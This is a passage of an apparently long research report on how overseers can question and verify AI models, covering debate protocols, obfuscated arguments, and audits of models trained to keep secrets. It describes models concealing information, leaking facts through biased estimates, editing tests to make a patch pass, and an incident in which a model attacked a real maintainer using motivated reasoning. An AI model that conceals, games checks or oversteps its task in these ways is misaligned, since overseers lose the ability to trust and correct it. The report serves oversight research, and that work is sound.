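For two of the three pairs on GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a good sign that the answer was right. The difference for the Gemini pair could be due to chance. In the Claude pair on the harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and 25% of its right ones, but this difference could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. An overseer who knows less than the model could easily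 do the same.

Sonnet was also told to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates come from one model under two sets of instructions, so they don't establish a bound on false acceptance.

### One prover and a few human judgments

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the person a smaller role. A program does the verifying and consults a human as rarely as possible. One example is a long legal contract, where someone would otherwise have to judge every passage. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box whose answers count as correct by definition, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes.

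No protocol of this kind can work for every task. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on robust tasks, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgments change.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 bug reports by cause and claims that most of them concern the parser. Suppose also that the true answer, whichever it is, would survive changes to 5% of the labels. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols would then work roughly as follows:

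1. The model sends a hash of its full list of labels. This is a short code computed from the list, and the model can't change the list afterwards without the mismatch showing, unless it can break the cryptography.
2. It proves to the program that the labels in the list add up to the claimed result.
3. The program picks entries at random, the model reveals them, and a person judges those reports.

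If the claim is false, more than 5% of the labels are wrong. The chance that 59 random checks all miss the wrong labels is below 5%, and 59 checks would also be enough for ten million reports. The claim that all 20 test files are unchanged is not robust, because a single edited file makes it false. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make some tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

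They also show that a single check can be enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but there is no known way to do this for human judgment.

A follow-up, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for the hash. Once the model has worked out its list, the verifier saves the model's state. It then asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This is much like questioning copies of a debater. In the paper's experiment, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for the full computation.

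The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. A coding agent can usually write to files, so an overseer would have to rewind those too.

### Errors that nobody can find

A second AI system might help with tasks that are not robust. If one side in an AI debate makes a false argument, the other points to the faulty step, and the judge has to examine only that step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argue in *AI safety via debate* that with perfect play, the judge could in theory settle questions far too hard to work through alone. This works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step.

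Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that an overseer often can't accept a claim without trusting the answers. They ran debates between people, mainly about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims it has no factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which one. Whichever statement they examine, the dishonest debater splits it again, and nearly every small statement the judge checks is true.

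The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to build such arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, it has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

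To the judge, a long dishonest argument with a hidden error looks the same as a long honest one. In both cases, one side says the argument holds and the other says it probably contains an error somewhere. Checking steps at random has almost no chance of finding one faulty step in a million. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to establish only arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many errors. Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust tasks rely on much the same kind of robustness.

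The problem could arise with the patch even if the model isn't hiding anything. The model could defend the patch with a thousand plausible statements about how the program behaves, and not know which one of them is false.

### Rejecting an argument without finding the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the second debater only has to estimate how likely each statement is to be true, and no longer has to find the error.

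1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
2. The prover breaks its argument into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They break that sub-claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach a statement that a human can judge.

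The prover earns points at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer. Later it earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false, and therefore that the argument fails, while giving each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, whose estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so it gains little. If the prover hides the error in the same way at the next level, the estimate there is off by only about one point.

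This method makes it harder for an honest prover to defend a sound argument. If the argument needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, an estimator that gives each a 90% probability can make it look doubtful. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable (this *ρ* is unrelated to the one in the evidence checks) if errors of probability at most *ε* in each sub-claim change the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. For a chain of ten sub-claims that must all be true, *ρ* is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, *ρ* is only 4, however many studies there are. For a patch, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if no single test is convincing.

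Only the honest prover needs stability. Without it, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but an honest estimator can still defeat a wrong answer. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

The guarantee is also weaker than Zhang and colleagues' bound in that it concerns average payoffs over many questions. This is suitable for training a model but doesn't ensure that the judge is right about a particular patch. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. Its limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, or about a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few sub-claims.

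### Claims without a list

Zhang and colleagues' organiser writes a complete list of requirements before the dialogue begins, so the model's answers cannot change it. Every possible conflict violates at least one requirement. An overseer can likewise use the project's directory to check the claim that the 20 test files are unchanged.

The claim "I have told you everything relevant about this patch" seldom comes with a complete list of relevant facts for the overseer to check. She would have to sample at random from all of them, including those she has never thought of. If the model writes the list, it can leave off the edited tests, just as it could leave them off the map in an examination dialogue. The claim "The patch is correct" is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues say that claims about how a program behaves on every input may fall outside their guarantees.

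The overseer can sometimes replace the broad claim with a narrower one that can be checked against a list. For example, the model might claim that none of the commands it ran changed a file outside the parser. If a system that the model cannot alter recorded those commands, the overseer can check every entry with a program or check a sample by hand. She would then find the edited tests even if she had not suspected that any were edited. But suppose the model has information that the patch will stop working when a supplier changes its data format next month. No file or command would reveal this, so she would have to ask the right question or hope that the model mentions it unprompted.

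## What have experiments on questioning language models found?

An overseer who has no list to check depends on the questions she asks. Researchers have tested how much a weaker judge or investigator can learn by questioning stronger models. Some of the experiments below impose rules on experts who have no secret, while others question models that have a secret but impose no rules. None tests a formal dialogue game on a respondent with a motive to hide something, but they still show where answers help an overseer and where she needs something else.

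### Debate and consultancy

In a consultancy, the judge hears from only one expert, who may be defending the right answer or the wrong one. The overseer's conversation about the patch is a consultancy. For example, when the question is about a long text that only the expert has read, a consultant defending a wrong answer can quote just the passages that favour it, and the judge won't know what is missing. In a debate, a second expert can quote the passages that the first left out.

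Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared the two arrangements. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* and report mixed results. In early reading comprehension tests, judges were often no more accurate with debate than with simpler methods. Later studies, including those by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), had better results with stronger debaters. But most successes came from tests where the experts could read the text and the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same material as the experts, debate could do worse than letting the judge answer directly.

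The overseer of the patch has both problems. She hasn't seen what happened to the test files, but a second expert with access to the change history could tell her. She may also be unable to judge whether the new parser code is right, even with every file open, and debate has a weaker record on that kind of problem.

The experiments may also make debate look more effective than it is. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which models often refused to defend an answer they considered wrong, or defended it less well than one they considered right. A model acting to get its wrong answer accepted would presumably argue harder for it.

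### Joint truth-seeking against debate

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative procedure they call disagreement resolution, which is close to comparing persuasion with inquiry. They gave pairs of expert models difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, and kept 620 on which the two models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the experts.

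In the debates, each expert defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each expert read the other's argument, looked for the point that caused the disagreement, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. In a third arrangement, double consultancy, the experts argued separately and the judge read both. The table gives the judges' accuracy, with a bottom row added for comparison.

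| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always believing the better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and test. But debate was a weak baseline, since on average it did no better than tossing a coin between the two experts, which would have been right half the time. For the first pair of experts, reading two separate arguments worked better than either kind of discussion. Always believing the generally better expert would have beaten all three procedures on average, and an overseer can often find out which expert that is by testing both models on questions with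 known answers.

In disagreement resolution, the experts reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in all but two of those. The result therefore almost always depended on which expert gave way. Jiang and colleagues counted the experts' moves and found that GPT-4o gave way at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. It switched away from 86% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones, so its agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Kimi K2 was more discriminating and switched away from 27% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones.

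No expert in the study was instructed to deceive. In every debate, one expert defended a wrong answer, but it had reached that answer itself. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution "similarly vulnerable" to a dishonest expert. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, however. If a dishonest expert never gave way and the other gave way as readily as GPT-4o, the two would usually reach a consensus on the dishonest expert's answer, and these judges would have accepted it. In a debate, the judges would at least have kept hearing the other side.

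The judges also asked no questions in any of the arrangements. Cooperation helped most when the judge was weakest. In a further test with the first pair of experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with the stronger ones. A judge who can't follow the arguments does better to rely on what honest experts agree on, but this is poor advice for an overseer who doubts that the experts are honest.

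All these models are well behind the best current ones, so the pattern in the results is now more useful than the percentages. It resembles the earlier pattern for inquiry dialogues, where the cooperative procedure works well as long as the participants really cooperate.

### True answers that serve another aim

Catching every false statement would not stop a respondent from choosing which true ones to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage can argue that the bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The debater wins honestly and the judge reaches the right verdict, but the judge also comes away with an impression about the cause that nobody has examined.

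They prove a result of this kind for a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. A debater claims that a long computation, parts of which may rely on human judgement, will probably end in "yes". The debater goes through the computation one step at a time and reports the probability that the next step gives a 1. The cross-examiner may challenge a report, and the verifier then checks only that step by sampling it repeatedly.

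The verifier has to tolerate small errors, because even an honest debater estimates these probabilities from samples. A debater can use this tolerance to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact that has no bearing on the debate. It adds a tiny amount Δ to every estimate if the fact is "yes" and subtracts Δ if it is "no". When Δ is small enough, an honest cross-examiner almost never has grounds for a challenge, and the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation warrants. The information the signal carries about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the fact is almost fully revealed. A debater that halves Δ needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount of information.

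Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. This can expose a deliberate lean because, unlike honest errors, it doesn't tend to cancel out over many steps. Over a window of *W* steps, the smallest lean that the check is sure to catch is proportional to 1/√*W*. By their formulas, *W* must exceed 256 for this guarantee to cover any of the leans that their first theorem shows are safe for the debater. Where the guarantee applies, the leaning debater wins at most one in 150 debates, and an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The verifier has to do extra checking.

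These are theorems, which Holland and colleagues did not test on language models. Their debater leaks a fact, while the overseer of the patch mainly worries about a model that conceals one, but the model can use the same freedom to conceal. If the overseer asks for a few examples of tests that cover the parser, the model can name three that it never edited. Each answer is true, the model's commitment store stays consistent, and the model has met its burden of production.

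Checking for a persistent bias would be harder for her than for Holland and colleagues' verifier, who can always sample the true probability and compare, because she would need to know what an unbiased selection of tests looks like. It is easier for her to pick the tests herself.

### Questioning models that keep a secret

An experimenter must know a model's secret to measure whether questions can uncover it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model, each to use a piece of information in its work and conceal it when questioned.

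| Model | Secret | What the auditor knew at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, based on Gemma 2 9B | A word, such as "gold", for which the model gives hints | That there is a secret word |
| Side constraint, based on Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in three sentences | That the model follows an encoded instruction |
| User gender, based on Gemma 2 9B | Whether the user is male or female | That the model knows the user's gender |

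The auditor, a smaller language model, received the target's response to one prompt, sometimes with further evidence, and guessed the secret. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction and one at each of the other secrets.

When the auditor asked directly, even with prompts designed to trick the target, the target mostly either gave the secret away or refused to answer. A refusal gave the auditor no useful information, which is the problem with "no comment" in an information-seeking dialogue.

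Two other methods did much better. In the first, the researchers wrote the opening words of the target's own answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In the second, they had the target write the user's next message, in a conversation where the assistant had just refused to reveal the secret but invited the user to guess it. Training had taught the model to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, and the idea was that this might not carry over to the user's lines. Both methods let the auditor uncover the secret more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. (Guessing alone would get the gender right half the time.)

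Both were much less effective for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language noticeably improved the results. Showing the target a series of conversations in which assistants revealed their secrets was largely ineffective.

The best methods in this experiment were therefore not questions in the sense of any dialogue game. Hamblin's players may ask, challenge and demand a resolution, but they may not write the other player's reply. An overseer with only an ordinary chat window can't write the model's reply either.

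Cywiński and colleagues tested single replies, so their study does not show that questioning fails. They acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have uncovered these secrets in a longer conversation without any special technique. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, which is a large advantage over someone with no particular reason to ask about test files.

*AuditBench* is closer to her position in that its hidden behaviours are more varied. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or a secret loyalty to some country. An AI investigator worked with a range of tools, and the most effective ones used other language models to write many different prompts for the target. This is a form of questioning, but it does not depend on what the target says about itself, since a model that denies favouring a country may still favour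 it in its answers to fifty questions about trade policy.

The difficulty of auditing a model depended heavily on how it was trained. Models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. More effective training not to confess made the audits harder still. A success rate from one set of artificial secrets is therefore a poor guide to how well auditors would find secrets that a model acquired in some other way, where there is no known answer to check against.

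### When answers and conduct differ

Even a respondent with nothing to hide can give answers that mislead the overseer about what it will do. The clearest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs.

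During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it would have stopped if it had understood the situation better. Their method resembles the questioning of copies described earlier. They added facts to the summary of past work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code. Some copies of the model then resumed the task, with a simulator in place of the internet. Others answered direct questions about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

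The 16 possible additions all suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. With about four of them, the copies being questioned usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the copies that resumed the task attacked as often as before, and with all 16 additions they attacked in every run. Most copies refrained from attacking only when the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then 3 of 25 attacked.

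Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where, when questioned, they said an attack would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, though it wrote more often in its reasoning that this might be a test of its alignment. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

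The copies that answered correctly were not lying and had no apparent reason to. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they could not test this without details of the training. Alternatively, the question itself may prompt a judgement that the model never makes while working. Models mentioned possible harm to real people in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

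The researchers found a similar pattern in 100 further simulated exercises they built. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing alignment.

Before the model starts on the patch, the overseer might ask whether it would be acceptable to edit the tests to make them pass. The model may honestly answer no and still edit them an hour later, so her question is a poor substitute for looking at the files. Telling it not to edit the tests would work better than asking, since the same evidence shows that an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks.

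The researchers asked each model whether the maintainer was real and why it thought so. In the answers, they found 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. As the task went on, it also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated.

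Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. The finding suggests that the challenge is a useful part of the dialogue games, because the argument about the file is open to an undercut. Anyone can make that undercut without inside knowledge by asking whether the evidence would look any different if the conclusion were false. An overseer who accepts the bare claim "the maintainer is simulated" without challenging it has no argument to undercut.

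The 100 exercises show that the incident was not a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 0% to 8%. Later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its high rate might not hold if it thought them real. It also recognised the replay of the incident as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the comparison between answers and conduct.

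All of this concerns cybersecurity exercises run with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The investigation also relied on what the models wrote in their answers and reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify either.

### Evidence from inside the model

One possible check is to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes before producing each word. The logit lens translates the numbers at an intermediate stage into the words the model would be likely to produce at that point. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used it on a model that was giving hints for the secret word "smile". The word stood out clearly at some intermediate stages, even though the model never wrote it.

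Cywiński and colleagues tried this and similar tools on their three models. The tools helped the auditor in most settings, but not as much as writing the start of the target's answer. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so an investigator trying to catch a lie as the model tells it may find nothing about the secret to read. The tools were more helpful when the model was doing ordinary work that required the secret. To learn whether a model knows that it edited the tests, an investigator should probably look at its activity while it writes the report, as well as when it answers her question.

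The tools can also mislead. One of them sometimes produced words for both genders when the auditor was trying to identify which one the model was assuming. In an earlier draft of the study, the tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, because the narrow training data had left traces of it throughout the model's activity. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data removed much of that advantage.

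*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces whole descriptions. One copy of a model learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark where AI investigators examined a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it. But training rewards descriptions for making the reconstruction accurate, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies by independent methods, and an overseer would also need independent confirmation before acting on a description.

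The need for such tools is growing because models are writing down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a few years, an investigation like UK AISI's might have much less written reasoning to read. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translations of internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

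For now, an investigator can use internal evidence to decide where to look or to strengthen a suspicion she already has, but not to certify that an answer is true, let alone complete. Most overseers also can't obtain this evidence. Cywiński and colleagues note that even outside auditors who test models before release generally see only inputs and outputs, so a software team reviewing a patch would have to rely on the developer to examine the model's internals.

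### A test of dialogue rules

Of the experiments in this report, the simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers as instructed comes closest to testing dialogue rules on an unwilling respondent. However, the verifier in that simulation did not keep a commitment store.

Researchers could properly test whether formal dialogue rules help by using existing models with known secrets, such as those from Cywiński and colleagues or *AuditBench*, and giving each questioner the same number of turns. One group would question freely. Another would keep a commitment store, put the burden of proof on the model and count unanswered questions against it. The questioners should not know what kind of secret to look for, because working that out is the hardest part of the overseer's problem and the part the rules help with least.

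It is not obvious which group would do better. The rules should make evasion harder and contradictions easier to spot. But following them takes up turns, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that a questioner may gain more by trying many different topics than by pressing hard on one. A strict record might also help the model keep track of what it has already denied.

The test would also need to include models with no secret, without the questioners' knowledge. Otherwise a questioner who accused every model of hiding something would never be wrong.

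## What rules could an overseer put into practice?

Researchers would have to write down the rules before running such a test. The set below combines parts of the formal systems in the earlier sections. It is only an illustration, since nobody has tested these rules together, and reviewing something other than a patch would require different details.

### Seven rules

| Rule | Move | Duty it creates | Deadline | Effect on the record | Failure it targets |
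|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed claim | The respondent states its claim, the version of the patch and what its key terms mean | To defend exactly that claim | Before the first question | The wording stays fixed, and any change starts a new review | Shifting claims and definitions |
| Three replies | The overseer asks a question | To answer, decline or say "I do not know" | The respondent's next turn | Shows the question and the type of reply, and counts anything else as declining | Evasion |
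| Reasons for refusal | The respondent declines | To give a reason, which the overseer may contest | The same turn | Shows the reason, and the point remains unproved | Silence without cost |
| Missing premises | The overseer asks what else an argument relies on, or what follows from a remark | To state the missing part | The respondent's next turn | Each addition becomes an assertion | Hidden assumptions and hints |
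| Recorded retraction | The respondent withdraws a statement | To say why, and what else relied on it | The same turn | Keeps the statement, with a note of the withdrawal | Quiet changes of story |
| Random checks | The overseer's program picks some of the cited evidence and compares it with independent copies | To let the program see the evidence | After the claim is fixed, without notice | Shows each result, and one failure ends the review | Consistent lies |
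| Default verdict | The overseer closes the review | To have supported every point the claim needs | After a set number of moves | Says "accepted" or "not proved", but never "false" | Stalling |

In the information-seeking protocol described earlier, the symbol *U* covered both ignorance and refusal. Here the model must specify which one applies. A false "I do not know" is then a recorded lie, which an overseer might detect by checking a log of the model's own commands.

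The short deadlines have precedents. In Fatio, a protocol that McBurney and Parsons use as an example, a speaker must justify an assertion immediately after someone questions or challenges it. Walton and Krabbe's permissive game also requires prompt replies, and it ends after a set number of turns, as Xydis and colleagues explain. Fatio also distinguishes questioning an assertion from challenging it, since only a challenger may have to defend her reasons for not accepting it. The overseer often has a doubt but no counterargument, so the seven rules only require her to ask.

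Some refusals are legitimate, such as when a file contains a password or a customer's data. The model can give that as its reason, and the overseer can ask a colleague with access to look at the file. The point remains unproved until someone does.

### Questions for an expert

These rules cover how the model must reply, but not what the overseer should ask. When she accepts a claim because the model made it, she is relying on an argument from expert opinion: the model has expertise in code, it asserts that the patch is correct, so the patch is probably correct. She can start with Walton's critical questions for this kind of argument.

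| Walton's question | In the patch case | Where to get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | How often does the model repair faults correctly? | Test tasks with known answers |
| Is it an expert in this field? | Does that record cover this programming language and this kind of project? | The same tests |
| What exactly did it assert? | Does "correct" mean that the fault is gone, or also that nothing else broke? | The fixed claim |
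| Is it personally reliable? | Has it misreported its work before? | Past reviews and the developer |
| Do other experts agree? | Do other programmers or models reach the same verdict? | Independent reviewers |
| What evidence supports the assertion? | What did the model run, and did it make or change any of the evidence it cites? | The model, followed by checks |

Only the questions about the model's assertion and evidence are worth asking the model itself. Asking whether it is reliable would be pointless, because an unreliable model could also answer yes.

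The second half of the evidence question adds to Walton's wording. It covers the edited tests, even if the overseer asking it has never thought of them. It would also cover a rewritten log or sample data that the model had cleaned up. A team could put the question on a standing list for every review and add to the list whenever it finds a new kind of problem.

### Arguments with a piece missing

People rarely state every premise of an argument. An argument with an unstated part is called an enthymeme. *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2008) gives the example of a man who tells his wife that she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. He doesn't add that people need umbrellas when rain is forecast, because he expects her to fill that in.

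In this system, each party has its own list of what it thinks both parties take for granted. The speaker may leave those premises out, and the hearer tries to complete the argument from her own list. If she can't, she makes a "quiz" move, and the speaker repeats the argument with one more premise. This continues until she can complete the argument, and it must end because in the worst case the speaker states the whole argument.

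Suppose the model argues that the patch is *correct* because the tests *pass*. The overseer can complete this argument by assuming that these are the project's original tests and that a patch which passes them is normally correct. Under Black and Hunter's strategy, a hearer quizzes only when she cannot complete the argument, so the overseer would agree. She would have supplied the false premise herself, without the model ever asserting it. An overseer should therefore ask for the missing premises even when she thinks she knows them, which Black and Hunter's protocol allows. But the protocol also lets a quizzed party move to close the dialogue instead of replying. Only the strategy requires a reply, so the illustrative rules have to add that requirement.

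Sometimes the unstated part of an argument is its conclusion. In *Towards a sound and complete dialogue system for handling enthymemes*, Xydis, Hampson and colleagues imagine two agents discussing whether to publish information about Bob's affair. One says that Bob is no longer a public figure, and the other replies that he is the UN envoy for the Middle East. The reply contradicts the first agent's claim only once the first agent asks "So what?" and the second adds that the post makes Bob a public figure.

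An overseer can also ask "So what?" when a model hints at a claim without making it. Suppose she mentions that three test files have new dates, and the model replies that a formatting tool runs whenever someone saves a change. The model has implied, but not said, that the tool changed these files. If she asks "So what?", it must either claim that the tool changed them, which she can check, or drop the suggestion.

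A later system, described in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022), also deals with misunderstandings. In one example, Bob tells Alice that she can't afford to eat out because she owes money. She replies that she has made a deal with her creditors. Bob asks what she had assumed, and learns that she was thinking of her bills, while he meant a debt to Kate. An overseer could similarly ask what the model took "the tests" in her question to mean. If the model answers, it can't later claim to have misunderstood her.

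These moves get a respondent to state a full argument, but not necessarily the one it had in mind. In the 2022 system the two can differ, because speakers may be dishonest. Xydis and colleagues prove that, in the system with the "So what?" move, a dialogue with incomplete arguments reaches the same result as one with complete arguments, but only if the participants are honest, understand each other correctly and continue until they have nothing left to add.

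A speaker can state every premise of an argument and still conceal an exception to it. The edited tests are an exception of this kind to the model's argument.

### Two reviews of the patch

Suppose the model edited three of the project's 20 test files to make them pass and believes the patch is probably correct anyway. The table shows a review of twelve moves with two versions of this model.

| Move | The model withholds but never lies | The model lies consistently |
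|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Claims that version 7 of the patch is *correct*, and defines "the tests" as the 20 files in the test directory | The same |
| 2. Overseer | Asks what evidence the claim relies on | The same |
| 3. Model | Answers *pass* and supplies the log | The same |
| 4. Overseer | Asks for the missing premise | The same |
| 5. Model | Adds that a patch which passes its tests is normally correct | The same |
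| 6. Overseer | Asks what could make this patch an exception | The same |
| 7. Model | Answers that the tests may miss some rare inputs | The same |
| 8. Overseer | Asks whether the model made or changed any of the evidence it cites | The same |
| 9. Model | Declines, because it changed many files and a full account would be long | Answers no |
| 10. Overseer | Contests the reason, and asks only for the files that affect the test log | Asks whether the model wants to correct any answer before she checks |
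| 11. Model | Declines, saying that she should judge the patch by its results | Stands by its answers |
| 12. Overseer | Closes the review with the verdict "not proved" | Has her program compare four random test files with the project's own copies, and decides by the result |

Demanding premises and asking about exceptions achieved nothing in either review. The model gave true but general answers, and it could leave out some exceptions without saying anything false.

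The model that only withholds had to decline the question at move 8, because answering no would have been a lie and answering yes would have revealed the edits. The default verdict then went against it, although the overseer still didn't know what it was hiding. If the question had not been on her list, the model could have finished the review without refusing to answer anything.

The lying model got through every question, so only the random checks could stop it. Four checks have a 51% chance of including at least one of the three edited files. With only 20 files, she should have the program compare them all, as the section on interactive proofs explained. The questioning still has some value, because if somebody finds the edits a month later, the model's "no" at move 9 is on the record and it cannot claim that nobody asked.

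An honest model would also sometimes answer yes at move 8, for instance if one of the old tests required the faulty behaviour, so that any correct patch had to change that test. The model would only have to name the file and explain the change, and the overseer would only have to read one test.

None of this would reveal the problem in the earlier example, where a supplier is about to change its data format. Both versions of the model could truthfully answer that they had not altered any evidence about that. The overseer could finish by asking whether the model knows of any other reason she might reject the patch. A model willing to lie would say no, but one that never lies would have to tell her about the format change or decline to answer, unless it had persuaded itself that the change was not a reason. The models in the cybersecurity exercises reasoned their way to convenient conclusions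 of that kind.

### What software can enforce

*Conceptual layers of dialogue game play* (Wells, 2012) distinguishes what a protocol permits from what is relevant and what is strategically good. Software can enforce most of the rules about what is permitted. A program can lock the wording of the claim and the version of the patch, pass the turn from one party to the other, and reject a reply that lacks one of the three labels. It can also keep withdrawn statements, pick files at random, and issue the default verdict when the moves run out.

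It is harder to tell whether a reply labelled "answer" answers the question. Someone also has to judge whether a reason for refusing is good enough, and whether the premise the model supplied is the missing one.

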